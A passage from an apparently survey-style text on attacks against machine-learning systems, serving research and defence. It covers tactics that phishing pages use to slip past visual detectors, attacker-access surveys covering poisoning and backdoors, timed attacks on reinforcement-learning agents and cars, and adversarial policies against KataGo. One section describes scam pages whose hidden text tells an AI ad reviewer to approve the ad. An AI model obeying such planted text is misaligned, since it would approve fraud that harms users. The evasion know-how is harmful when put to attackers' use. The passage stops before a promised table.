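The second case study comes closest to observing real attackers. A security company's commercial detector combined several image classifiers that recognised logos, compared pages visually and looked for login forms. It sent pages with an inconclusive combined score to a human analyst. In July 2022 the detector processed hundreds of thousands of pages and marked 9,174 of those imitating the 40 most-targeted sites as uncertain.

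Two of the researchers went through these screenshots looking for anything that might be a deliberate attempt at evasion, and stopped when they had 100. That took about 4,600 pages. Most of the rest had confused the detector for innocent reasons, such as a new logo that was missing from its training data. The 100 pages used these tactics, sometimes several at once:

| Tactic | Pages |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
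| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Duplicate forms or grids of images | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| Disguised "log in" wording | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

Many of these tactics interfere with software that reads text from images. To use them, a phisher needs to know only that detectors look for names, logos and login boxes. Testing a page against this detector would have required the phisher to subscribe to the company's product, visit the page and wait to see whether it reached the blocklist.

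The sample could miss some attacks for two reasons. It contains only pages that left the detector uncertain, so a page that fooled it completely would never have reached the analysts. The researchers also chose the 100 pages by eye, and a well-made gradient attack can be invisible. They concede that they can't prove how anyone made a given page. The study therefore shows that simple tricks are common and can confuse a commercial detector, but it can't rule out sophisticated attacks.

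Later work supports the first of those findings. *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (2024) includes a manual analysis of 6,000 detection failures. Removing the logo defeated detectors that identify a brand by its logo, because they had no brand to compare with the web address. One page that evaded detection showed Facebook's name in capitals and a different font. IRONSCALES, an email-security company, describes a phishing message that showed the impersonated brand's name legibly only inside an image, where text scanners would not find it. Invisible characters broke up the name in the message headers, and the sender used a genuine, long-established domain to get past reputation checks. Each trick targeted a different part of the detection pipeline, and none required access to a model.

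### Queries against days of work

The third case study is a 2021 contest. Contestants received ten phishing pages and had to alter the pages' code so that each page looked the same in a browser but scored below 0.1 on seven detectors, each of which returned the probability that a page was phishing. Ties went to whoever had used the fewest queries. Four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors.

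| Place | Queries | Timing of submissions |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 320 | Day 31 to day 42 |
| 2nd | 343 | Day 31 to day 41 |
| 3rd | 608 | Day 5 to day 12 |
| 4th | 9,982 | Day 17 to day 42 |

Testing all ten pages on all seven detectors takes 70 queries, so the winners used the equivalent of fewer than five full rounds. Their attack needed the fewest queries, which is the usual academic measure of an attack's efficiency. But the winning team was two people who finished on the last day of a 42-day contest, while third place went to one person who finished in 12 days. The winners therefore spent up to 84 person-days and the third-place entrant up to 12, though the organisers didn't log hours, so nobody knows how much of that time either team spent working.

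The winners and the third-placed contestant relied on detailed knowledge of how web pages work. The fourth team probably automated its search, which took far more queries and perhaps much less effort. The winners said they had considered training a copy of the detectors, the surrogate method, but dropped the idea when they saw how few queries the leader had used. Fraudsters don't compete to use the fewest queries. If queries are free and skilled labour is expensive, automated search may be cheaper for them, so this case is better evidence for counting human time than for the claim that real attackers avoid optimisation.

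Apruzzese and colleagues also describe a malware contest from 2020, in which entrants had to disguise 50 malicious programs without breaking them. The best defence stopped 77% of the submitted malware. The winning attackers still got every sample past every detector, mainly by embedding each one inside another program.

### The cheapest attack that works

An attacker who wants money will attack only if the expected gain exceeds the cost, and will prefer the method with the highest expected profit. As a hypothetical example, suppose a phishing page costs $5 to put up and earns $50 if it survives the detector. With a blurred logo, half the pages survive, for an average profit of $20 per page. An optimised attack raises survival to 95% and profit to $42.50 per page, but it costs $2,000 to develop, so it becomes the more profitable method only at the 89th page.

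Whether the phisher gets that far depends on the defender. In an online exchange that Apruzzese and colleagues reprint, Konstantin Berlin, then head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued that optimising an attack is inexpensive compared with building a tool whose products vary enough to share no recognisable mark. He bet that Sophos would block most published attacks within hours if somebody used them at scale, forcing the attacker to rewrite the tool. If that happened after 50 pages in the example above, the optimised attack would have earned $125 and the blurred logo $1,000.

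The same reasoning suggests that a phisher who finds one bank's customers well protected will imitate another bank, or look for people whose email provider has a weaker filter. The case studies don't follow individual attackers, so they don't show how often this happens. The reasoning also applies only to attackers who don't care whom they rob. Someone who wants to get into one particular company can't switch to an easier one, and may think it worth spending the $2,000 on a single page.

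Defenders make a similar calculation, weighing the cost of a countermeasure against the likelihood of an attack and the damage it would do. The company that pays for the defence is not always the one that suffers the damage. If ransomware gets past a detector, the customer may pay the ransom, while the detector's maker may lose almost nothing if its contract excludes liability.

Academic papers have mostly left out the money and human effort an attack takes. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed the 88 papers on attacking or defending learning systems that appeared at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 63% tested on images, and 5% dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusion. Only 20% experimented on a deployed system. Three papers gave a cost in dollars, and Apruzzese and colleagues found none that measured human effort.

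### How much access outsiders have

Simple tactics could also be common because outsiders can't get the access that sophisticated ones need. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 people who build or run AI systems for *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2024), recruiting them through social media, professional networks and online AI communities between April and July 2023. The questionnaire was anonymous and had 43 questions, and respondents with several projects answered for one. The researchers compared the access that third parties had with the access that six well-studied attacks assume. The table splits evasion into its white-box and black-box forms.

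| Attack | What an outsider must reach | Respondents reporting this |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Training data | 6.6% |
| Backdoor | Training data and model inputs | 4.7% |
| Evasion, white-box | The model and its inputs | 4.1% |
| Evasion, black-box | Model inputs only | 34.6% |
| Model stealing (copying a model through its answers) | Inputs and outputs | 35.3% |
| Membership inference (finding out whether a record was in the training data) | Inputs and outputs | 37.3% |
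| Attribute inference (deducing properties of the training data) | The model's parameters | 4.8% |

Each attack's basic assumption held for at least one respondent. But the access a black-box attack needs was about eight times as common as white-box access, and a quarter of respondents gave outsiders no access at all.

The amounts of access assumed in research papers matched practice less well. Of the 11 black-box evasion methods in the comparison, eight needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, but only 4.8% of respondents set a limit in that range. About 16% allowed fewer than 100 queries, about 16% allowed any number, and 36.5% allowed none. An attack that needs 1,000 queries could reach about 24% of the systems in the sample, while one that needs a handful could reach about 44%. The newest label-only attacks on image classifiers often succeed within 50 queries, so they can reach many more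 systems than the methods in this comparison.

Poisoning research showed a similar mismatch. Thirteen of 16 papers assumed that the attacker could alter 10% to 30% of the training data, but fewer than 11% of respondents took that share of their data from public sources. However, many respondents who kept their training set closed had taken part of it from public sources, so an outsider might be able to tamper with that data before they collected it.

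These figures are self-reported, the sample is weighted towards Europe and North America, and up to a quarter of respondents skipped at least one of the main access questions. Respondents could report only the access they knew about. A criminal with a stolen staff password has much more access, so Grosse and colleagues warn that real exposure may be higher. They suggest limited access may help explain why so few incidents become known.

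### Why few sightings may not mean few attacks

A successful evasion attack leaves a wrong answer in a log, but that answer doesn't show how the attacker found it. In a poster for the paper, Apruzzese and colleagues accept that real attackers may compute gradients, and call for forensic methods that could detect this. Until such methods are in use, repeating that nobody has seen a gradient attack adds little evidence. For example, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes this claim about network intrusion detectors, but cites Apruzzese and colleagues for it. The paper's own reasons are better evidence. Outsiders have no normal way to query such a detector, and the properties it measures constrain one another, so an attacker can't change them freely.

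Attackers may also not have needed better methods yet. If blurred logos work, they have no reason to try harder until detectors learn to recognise those logos. In the exchange with Berlin, the researcher Battista Biggio defended academic attacks by arguing that they lead to defences that make attacks harder to carry out. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) argues that a defence must also withstand attacks that haven't been invented yet. It broke seven of nine recently accepted defences, some of which had seemed strong only because they disrupted the gradient calculation.

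Gradients may only be a faster way to find a weakness that cruder methods can also find. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) defends its gradient-based attack on these grounds, suggesting that a real attacker could instead make random changes and keep whichever worked best. That would take more attempts, and whether a criminal could make them depends on the query limits and monitoring around the model.

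Apruzzese and colleagues accept worst-case research and object mainly to reviewers who reject any defence that assumes a weaker attacker. In line with Kerckhoffs' principle, one reviewer of their paper said that a defence may assume attackers can only send queries, but not that they don't know how the defence works.

### Signs of change since 2025

Fraudsters have started writing text for language models to read. In December 2025 Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported a scam advertisement for "military glasses" whose web page contained hidden text telling an AI reviewer to approve the ad. The page contained 24 separate attempts, concealed or encoded in different ways. This took more work than blurring a logo, but the fraudsters were still guessing, trying many versions of one request in the hope that one would get through. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed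 case in which such an attack had fooled a working ad-review system.

Across the wider set of pages that Unit 42 collected, 85.2% of the methods for getting a model to comply were social engineering, such as claiming to be an administrator. The most common way to deliver the instructions was ordinary visible text.

Google looked for similar instructions in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Most were pranks, attempts to improve search rankings or efforts to keep AI agents away, but some were malicious, SecurityWeek reported. The researchers found few advanced attacks and concluded that attackers had not yet used the published research at scale, according to a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*. Detections of malicious instructions still rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, according to daily.dev's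 summary of the study. Because the scan searched for known patterns and left out social media, it was less likely to find new tricks than familiar ones.

Incident collections show a similar pattern. *When Your AI Becomes a Target* analyses 32 security incidents and traces many of them to neglect of standard security and privacy practices. Adversa AI (2025), which sells security testing, attributes 35% of real-world AI incidents to simple prompts. Both collections necessarily omit attacks that nobody noticed.

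The cost of expertise may now be changing faster than attackers' habits. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) warns that investigators often can't tell whether an attacker used AI, and that such use is probably more common than any security company can prove. The report concerns ordinary hacking, but the optimised phishing attack was also expensive because it required expertise and programming time. If an AI assistant cut the attack's development cost from $2,000 to $200, the attack would become more economical than the blurred logo after nine pages instead of 89.

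## Choosing when to attack a game-playing agent

A program that plays a game or drives a car makes a series of decisions, each of which changes the situation it faces next, whereas a phishing detector judges each page separately. Engineers often train such game-playing or driving programs by reinforcement learning, in which the program, called an agent, takes actions in an environment and receives numerical rewards. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that turns its observations into actions, so that the agent collects as much reward as possible over time.

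An attacker who can alter what the agent sees must decide when to do it. In the video game Pong, a wrong move does no harm while the ball is far away, but it loses a point when the ball is about to arrive. An early attack on such agents altered every frame regardless of where the ball was, which also gave a defender a chance to detect it in any frame.

### At most Γ attacks in L steps

Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, treated timing as an optimisation problem. Suppose that one game, or episode, lasts L time steps and that the attacker may interfere in at most Γ of them. Let s_t be the true observation at step t and δ_t the perturbation prepared for it. The switch b_t is 1 if the attacker uses that perturbation and 0 if not, so the agent sees s_t + b_t·δ_t. The attacker's problem is then:

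minimise R(s₁ + b₁δ₁, ..., s_L + b_Lδ_L) over all b_t and δ_t, where each b_t is 0 or 1 and b₁ + ... + b_L ≤ Γ

R is the agent's expected total reward. Γ limits the number of times the attacker can intervene in a live run, much as a query budget limits queries in attacks on classifiers.

Finding an exact solution is hard because the problem mixes yes-or-no choices with continuous ones. There are about 1.2 billion ways to choose six steps out of 100, and each choice needs its own perturbations. The attacker also can't compare the options on a recording of one game, because a successful attack at step 10 changes what the agent sees from step 11 on. Lin and colleagues therefore used a simple rule to decide when to attack and an existing method to compute the perturbation.

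### Attacking when the agent has a strong preference

Their rule measures how much the agent prefers its favourite action to its least favourite:

c(s_t) = max π(s_t, a) - min π(s_t, a)

Here π(s_t, a) is the probability that the policy gives to action a, and the maximum and minimum are taken over all available actions. If the agent estimates the value of each action instead, the attacker first converts those values into probabilities. The attacker acts when c(s_t) reaches a threshold β, on the reasoning that a well-trained agent has a strong preference only where the other actions would earn less reward. The attacker then uses the agent's own network to compute a small perturbation that makes the agent take its least preferred action.

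In Lin and colleagues' Pong example, the ball is far from the paddle at step 25 and the agent has almost no preference between actions. At step 84 the ball is close and the agent strongly prefers to move up. If, to use made-up numbers, three actions had probabilities of 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32 at step 25, then c, the highest probability minus the lowest, would be 0.03. If the probabilities were 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 at step 84, c would be 0.88. An attacker with a threshold of β = 0.5 would therefore wait at step 25 and attack at step 84. When the researchers altered frame 84, the agent moved down and missed the ball. Altering frame 25 had no effect on the score.

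The researchers tested this "strategically timed" attack on five Atari games, using agents trained by two methods, DQN and A3C. On average, attacking 25% of the steps reduced the score as much as attacking all of them. The DQN agents were easier to attack in most of the games. The researchers attacked less often to avoid detection, but they didn't test the attack against a detector.

The threshold β also controls the budget only indirectly. Raising it makes attacks rarer, but the attacker can't tell in advance how many steps of a new game will exceed it.

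### Luring the agent to a chosen state

The same paper describes an "enchanting" attack, which tries to bring the agent to a particular state H steps later. It needs a video prediction model, trained on recordings of the game, that predicts future frames from the current one and a list of actions. The attacker proceeds as follows:

1. Sample 2,000 action sequences and predict where each would lead.
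2. Keep the 400 that end closest to the target, sample new sequences resembling them, and repeat.
3. Perturb the current frame so that the agent takes the first action of the best sequence.
4. Observe what happens and plan again from the new state.

Replanning after every step lets the attacker recover when a perturbation fails. When the target was fewer than 40 steps away, the attack reached it more than 70% of the time in three of the five games. It did worse in Seaquest and ChopperCommand, where enemies appear at random and the video model predicted less accurately.

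Lin and colleagues suggest that such an attack could steer a self-driving car into an obstacle, but they tested it on easier targets. They generated each target state by playing random actions from the starting point, so they knew the agent could reach it. Most states generated this way are not especially dangerous.

### Predicting the damage first

A strong preference at one step says little about what will happen several steps later. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried to predict the consequences directly. In their critical-point attack, the attacker trains a model of the environment and considers every way of forcing the agent's next N actions. For each one, the model predicts the state M steps ahead, and the attacker compares it with the state that would follow without an attack:

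damage = |T(s′_{t+M}) - T(s_{t+M})|

T measures how much danger the agent is in, s′ is the predicted state after an attack, and s is the predicted state without one. If the damage exceeds a threshold, the attacker carries out that sequence. Otherwise, the attacker waits one step and repeats the calculation.

In TORCS, a driving simulator, T was the car's distance from the centre of the road. The attacker tried 200 steering angles for a single step and predicted where each would put the car three steps later. In one example, no angle did enough damage at step 36, but at step 64 one would have taken the car far off course by step 67. In a separate check, the model's predictions of which attacks would cause a crash were right 81.5% of the time.

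In the second method, the antagonist attack, the attacker trains another agent whose reward is the negative of the victim's. At each step, this antagonist decides whether to attack and which wrong action to force, until it runs out of attacks. The attacker doesn't have to define danger. The table lists the number of attacked steps each method needed for a similar effect.

| Task | Strategically timed | Critical-point | Antagonist |
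|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Breakout | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| TORCS | About 80 of 400 | 1 | Not tested |

In these tests the strategically timed attack needed only 9% of the steps in Pong and 4.5% in Breakout, below the 25% average that Lin and colleagues reported. The newer methods therefore need only a few fewer steps in Atari games, a much smaller advantage than a comparison with the older paper would suggest.

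The gap is much larger in TORCS, and Sun and colleagues found that the timing of the attacks explains it. The driving agent earns reward for speed, so it has strong preferences on straight road, where it can earn the most. The threshold rule therefore triggered attacks there, although a brief steering error on a straight is rarely disastrous. The critical-point attack came when the car was near a corner and less stable. The threshold rule also needs a fixed list of actions to compare, so the researchers had to train a separate agent with a limited set of steering angles to test it.

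More recent experiments also cast doubt on using an agent's preferences to find its weak moments. In *Finding the Weakest Link*, Standen, Kim and Szabo (2026) altered the messages that one agent in a team received and compared several rules for timing the attack. In one test, up to 20 simulated cars shared a road network with four junctions and averaged 0.14 collisions per episode without an attack. Attacking a quarter of the steps raised the average to 8.08 under Lin and colleagues' rule and to 13.55 under a new rule based on gradients. When three quarters of the steps were attacked, the older rule caused more collisions than the new one, 22 compared with 15.29.

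Another rule changed the victim's action at every attacked step but caused almost no extra collisions. In a navigation game, some attacks improved the team's score. The agents had learned mediocre strategies, so their preferred action was not always the best one, and changing it sometimes helped.

### What better timing requires

| Attack | Needed from the agent | Needed from the environment |
|---|---|---|
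| Strategically timed | Its network and current preferences | Nothing further |
| Enchanting | Its network | A model that predicts future frames |
| Critical-point | Its network, to predict its actions as well | A model that predicts future states, and a measure of danger |
| Antagonist | Its network and its rewards | Many practice episodes |

All four attacks also require a demanding form of access, because the attacker must read each observation and quickly compute and apply a change before the agent acts. In the simulated robot tasks that Sun and colleagues used, a step lasts about 4 milliseconds. An attacker can pause a simulator while computing a perturbation but can't pause a physical robot.

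The number of attacked steps doesn't include the attacker's preparation. Sun and colleagues trained their prediction models on about 20 million frames, and for the Atari games these models read the game's internal memory instead of the screen. The antagonist relies on training instead of expert knowledge, and that training took 8 million frames for the robot tasks. It then needed to attack at one to five steps, depending on the robot.

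An attacker without the agent's network can train a substitute. In *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, He, Yu and colleagues (2026) give their black-box attacker an undisturbed copy of the victim's environment. The attacker trains their own agent there, possibly by a different method from the victim's, and practises the attack on it. As with surrogates for image classifiers, the attack then has to transfer to the real target. The attack is black-box only in what the attacker knows, since they still need to alter the real agent's observations.

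A tight budget makes learning harder for the attacker as well, because an adversary that can rarely attack gets little experience of attacking. Fan, Lei and Chang (2025), in *Sharpening the Spear*, dealt with this by first training an attacker to imitate successful earlier attacks on simulated cars. Episodes lasted at most 30 steps. The imitator caused these collision rates:

| Largest perturbation | Attacks allowed | Left turn | Merging from a slip road |
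|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4 | 51% | 16% |
| 0.05 | 7 | 67% | 53% |
| 0.10 | 4 | 69% | 8% |
| 0.10 | 7 | 83% | 46% |

When the car was merging, allowing three more attacks made a large difference, but doubling the perturbation size didn't help. A threat model that limits only the perturbation size would not account for the number of attacks. In the setting with the smallest budgets, a new attacker guided by the imitator raised the collision rate by more than 10% over one that learned from scratch. The victims had trained for only 14,000 steps, so better-trained victims might be harder to crash.

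### Attacking a machine with known states

Many robots and vehicles combine several learned models under an explicit set of operating modes. Engineers describe such a system as a finite-state machine, which is always in one of a fixed list of states and moves between them by known rules. Choi, Alfeld and Ma show how to compute an attack policy that gives the attacker's best action in every state of such a system (*Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems*, work in progress, November 2026).

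They assume that the attacker knows the whole state machine but only partly understands the models inside it. For each state s and action a, the attacker knows the probability α(s, a) of fooling the models into choosing that action. The attacker also knows how the machine usually behaves. In slightly simplified notation, the probability of moving from s to s′ when the attacker tries to force a is:

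α(s, a) · [1 if a leads to s′, otherwise 0] + (1 - α(s, a)) · P(s′ | s)

P(s′ | s) is the probability that the machine would move to s′ if left alone. The first term covers a successful attack, and the second covers a failed one. The attacker receives a reward for reaching a target state, and the reward shrinks with every step of delay. The attack is therefore itself a reinforcement-learning problem, and it is small enough for standard methods to solve exactly.

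In the paper's example, the attacker wants to make a self-driving car stop. The car is keeping its lane, and in the simplest case the attacker can lead it towards a stop through either "decelerating" or "parking". Everything about the two routes is the same except the chance of forcing the final move to "stopped". Suppose that this chance is 80% from decelerating and 40% from parking, and that a car left alone in either state would stop at the next step a third of the time. The car then stops at the next step with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 1/3, or 87%, from decelerating and 0.4 + 0.6 × 1/3, or 60%, from parking. The attacker should make it decelerate. (The paper has the attacker prefer the route with the smaller chance of success, which contradicts its own definitions and is presumably a slip.)

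The best attack on a car that is keeping its lane depends on models that the car isn't yet using. If parking relies on GPS, a weakness in the GPS model can change what the attacker does on the open road. The best attack also depends on how the car normally behaves. A fake obstacle may stop a car that drives cautiously, but one that usually overtakes will drive around it.

When the attacker has a deadline, the best action also depends on how much time is left. Choi and colleagues only sketch this extension, but a made-up example illustrates it. Suppose a fake emergency signal stops the car immediately but works only 10% of the time, while a fake obstacle makes it decelerate 80% of the time. If either fails, the car stays in its lane. With two steps left, starting with the obstacle gives a 71% chance of a stop in time, against 19% for trying the signal twice. With one step left, the obstacle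 is useless and the attacker should try the signal.

This model has no equivalent of Γ, so the attacker may attempt an attack at every step. It also assumes that a failed attack leaves the car's behaviour unchanged, though in practice it might cause a third action. The researchers have not tested the method on a real vehicle, where estimating the success probabilities could be the hardest part.

### Detecting and withstanding rare attacks

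Rare attacks are harder to detect, and Rani and Franceschetti (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, work out by how much for one kind of detector. They consider an attacker who replaces the feedback from a machine with a simulation of it. The detector compares the value the agent expected from each action with the reward and the new state that followed. An imperfect simulation shifts the average difference. Detection without false alarms is guaranteed in the long run only if

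ν · Φ > 2(1 + γ) · ε

Here ν is the fraction of time under attack, Φ is the smallest shift that the attacker's errors cause, γ is the weight the agent gives to future rewards, and ε is a bound on the agent's own errors. If the attacker is active a quarter of the time, the agent's estimates must be four times as accurate as under a constant attack, and if it is active at one step in 400, they must be 400 times as accurate. The attacker in this model fakes the whole signal instead of slightly altering it, and the experiments covered only constant attacks, so these numbers may not apply to the attacks above.

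A detector could examine each step separately instead of averaging. *PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) does this for backdoored agents by learning what an agent normally does and scoring each step by how unfamiliar it looks. Across seven games, an attacked step scored higher than a normal one about 86% of the time. If that figure held for a single attacked step in an episode of 400 steps, more than 50 normal steps would, on average, score higher than the attacked one.

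A single altered frame may have less effect on agents with recurrent networks, which base each decision on a sequence of observations, according to evidence cited in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024). But this memory can also preserve an error. *ARB4WM* (2026), a set of robustness tests for agents that plan with a learned model of the world, includes attacks on every nth frame to test whether small errors build up in this way.

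The most direct defence is to train the agent against an attacker who chooses when to attack. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this for teams of agents, using a planner to pick the critical steps. Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense*, do it for driving and describe defences against such attacks as largely unexplored. Their adversary has a fixed number of attacks and earns reward only for causing serious failures such as collisions. Because attacks are rare, the driving agent sees few examples, so the researchers store attacked and normal experience separately and train on enough of both.

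The resulting agent crashed in 3.67% of episodes under the standard test conditions, or about one in 27. Its collision rate was at least 22.66% lower than those of earlier methods in every case tested. It also had fewer collisions than the earlier methods under continuous attack, so concentrating on critical moments didn't leave it exposed the rest of the time.

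## The computing power needed to beat KataGo at Go

Attackers who time their interference with a game-playing agent have to alter what the agent observes. An ordinary opponent can't do that, but can choose moves that lead the agent into situations it handles badly. Researchers call a program trained to do this an adversarial policy. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained two adversarial policies against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, and calculated how much computing power each took.

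In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually of 19 × 19 points. A player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and wins by controlling more of the board at the end. KataGo learned by playing against itself. Given a position, its neural network outputs a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of who will win. KataGo can also search possible continuations before moving. Search is measured in visits, each of which examines roughly one more position. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays like a weak professional without search and better than any human with more than 128 visits per move.

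### What the attacker can do

During a game, the attacker can only place stones or pass, like any other player. They can run KataGo's network on any position but can't read its parameters or compute gradients, so their access is gray-box. KataGo's parameters are public, but the researchers chose not to use them. KataGo doesn't learn during the attack. This threat model fits an attacker who has a copy of a Go program and can run it freely.

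This attack wouldn't suit an attacker who can only send queries to a service. The adversary examines 600 positions before each move, and about half of them require running KataGo's network. If it makes 100 moves per game, a million training games take about 30 billion queries. Of the attacks on image classifiers described earlier, the one that used the most queries needed 2.7 million.

### Training against a fixed opponent

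The adversary plays against a frozen copy of KataGo and learns only from its own moves, because the aim is to exploit KataGo and not to imitate it. It also needs a different kind of search. An ordinary search assumes that the opponent will look for good replies, so it rejects any trap that a good player would avoid. Wang and colleagues changed this assumption. When it is the adversary's turn in position x, the search explores the move c with the highest value of

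V(c) + α · π(c) · √(S(x) - 1) / (1 + S(c))

V(c) is the average estimated result of the positions explored after c, and π(c) is the probability that the adversary's policy gives to c. S(x) and S(c) are the numbers of positions explored from x and from c onwards, and α sets the balance between the two terms. The first term favours moves that have gone well so far, and the second favours plausible moves that the search has hardly tried. On KataGo's turns, the search picks a reply at random, using the move probabilities from KataGo's own network. The adversary therefore plans against the moves KataGo is likely to make, including its mistakes.

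This treats KataGo as if it never searched. A more accurate version simulates KataGo's search at each of KataGo's turns, but that multiplies the computation by the number of visits simulated. Even a small simulation can help. The researchers examined five games that the adversary had lost through its own mistakes against KataGo at a million visits per move. Simulating only 100 of those visits was enough to correct the losing move in three of the games.

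The adversary starts with random parameters and would lose almost every game against KataGo at full strength, so it would learn little. It therefore trains first against an early version from KataGo's published training history and moves on to a later one when it wins more than half its games. In the longer of the two training runs, KataGo's search then increased in steps from none to 131,072 visits per move. This curriculum would be harder to build if the developer had released only the finished program.

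### Two attacks and their costs

The first adversary learned to trick KataGo into passing too early. It claims one corner and leaves stray stones in the rest of the board, which KataGo dominates. When KataGo passes, the adversary passes too, and the game ends. Under the scoring rules for computer Go, KataGo gets no points for territory that still contains enemy stones. KataGo had trained under these rules, and the researchers had set it to play by them. Some people still saw the result as a quirk of the rules, because human players would normally agree to remove those stones and count the game as a win for KataGo.

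This passing attack won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, but only 15% when KataGo used eight visits per move and none when it used 32. A hand-written program that needed no training and played random moves around the edge of the board won 45% of its games when KataGo played Black without search. It too was nearly useless once KataGo searched a little.

The researchers then patched KataGo so that it could pass only when passing was safe. The passing adversary lost every game against the patched version, so they trained another adversary from scratch. The new adversary used what they call the cyclic attack. It lets KataGo surround a small group of its stones, which joins KataGo's stones into a ring, and then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. A human could easily save the ring, but KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning usually stays above 99% until shortly before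 the capture. David Wu, KataGo's developer, suspects that as the network passes information around the ring, it counts the same empty points repeatedly and so rates the ring as very safe.

The cyclic adversary won 95.7% of games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits per move. Against the unpatched version it won 97.3% at 4,096 visits, 82% at a million and 72% at ten million, though the last two figures come from 50 games each. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The researchers also returned KataGo to five positions where it had made its losing mistake and gave it a billion visits to find a better move. It chose a losing move in all five.

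They measured training costs in GPU-days, where one GPU-day is a day's work by one Nvidia V100 chip.

| Program | GPU-days | Share of KataGo's compute | Training games | Share of KataGo's games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing adversary | 20.4 | 0.13% | 92,000 | 0.16% |
| Cyclic adversary | 2,223 | 14% | 1.01 million | 1.8% |
| KataGo | 15,881 | 100% | 56.6 million | 100% |

A hundred chips could train the cyclic adversary in about three weeks. Counting games alone would understate the attack's computing, relative to KataGo's training, by a factor of almost eight. The adversary's training games took about 190 seconds of GPU time each on average, while KataGo's took about 24. Most of the difference comes from the end of the curriculum, when KataGo was searching heavily before every move and the attacker had to supply the computing for that search.

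An attacker could also have stopped training earlier. The cyclic adversary won 65% of games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits after 750 GPU-days, or 4.7% of KataGo's compute, and 94% after 1,206 GPU-days, or 7.6%. The last 1,000 GPU-days raised its win rate by less than two percentage points. That extra training may have helped more when KataGo searched more. In a sample of games that the final version won against KataGo at ten million visits, the capture came about eight moves after KataGo's last chance to escape, compared with about six in an older version's wins against much lighter search.

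The percentages depend on an uncertain estimate of KataGo's own training. Its developers had documented 6,730 GPU-days for an early phase, and Wang and colleagues scaled this up by the amount of training data used since, which they regarded as a lower bound. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, later put the total at 21,681 GPU-days, which reduces the cyclic adversary's share to about 10%. GPU-days also depend on the chip. By the first team's conversion rates, a newer A100 does the work of about three V100s, so the same attack would take roughly 700 A100-days. (A count in FLOPs, which some research on language models uses, would avoid this problem.)

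### Testing whether the adversary is just better at Go

A strong Go program trained with less computing power would also beat KataGo, but it would be an advance in Go and not an attack. Wang and colleagues distinguish the two by looking for a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats human amateurs, and human amateurs beat the adversary. If the adversary were stronger than KataGo overall, the amateurs should lose to it as well.

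One of the researchers, a novice, beat the cyclic adversary by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. The team also let the public play the adversary on an online Go server for a month. After more than 2,300 games, its rank was about 17 kyu, which is beginner level. The adversary was at some disadvantage against humans because its search still predicted KataGo's replies. The researchers doubt that this mattered much, since the adversary also did badly against some other versions of KataGo.

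The cycle also casts doubt on the idea that a program trained against itself should end up with few exploitable weaknesses. Earlier research had supported that idea by suggesting that such cycles become rarer in games like Go as players get stronger. KataGo had played more than 50 million games against itself without fixing this weakness.

### Reusing a known attack

Wang and colleagues ran the cyclic adversary, without further training, against two other superhuman programs. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. These are low rates, but even the best human players almost never beat such programs.

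People reused the attack much more successfully. A Go expert on the team studied the adversary's games and then, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot run by someone else. The expert also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would make a human professional almost unbeatable. Other players have since used the method against several more programs, including FineArt and Sai. A less skilled player may manage it too. In the Go forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, gennan mentions a report that a 5-kyu player, an amateur well below expert level, succeeded once.

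The expert used no GPU-days for training and had no access to the bot's network. Discovering the attack had required a copy of KataGo, its training history and up to 2,223 GPU-days, but the expert could use it with only game records, skill and time to study. The attack probably transferred better when a person played it because a person can understand the idea and adjust to a different opponent, while the adversary's search kept predicting KataGo's moves. Keeping a program secret may therefore not protect it if an attacker can develop the method on a similar public one.

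### How defences changed the price

Tseng and colleagues propose a measure called training-compute robustness. It is the least computing power needed to train an adversary that wins at least a chosen share of games against a victim, where the victim uses a fixed amount of computing per move and the adversary uses no more than that. Nobody can try every training method, so experiments can only give an upper limit. The measure also depends on access, because an attacker who has the victim's parameters can win half the games without any training by playing a copy of the victim against it.

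In December 2022, KataGo's developer introduced the first defence against the cyclic attack by starting 0.08% of KataGo's training games from positions in which the attack was under way. By May 2023 the original cyclic adversary won none of 400 games at 1,600 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained it further, and it began winning again. Tseng and colleagues later attacked newer versions of KataGo and two other defences. The table shows the strongest cyclic attack on each version. "Extra training" leaves out the computing power used to train the older adversary from which most attacks started, while "total" includes it.

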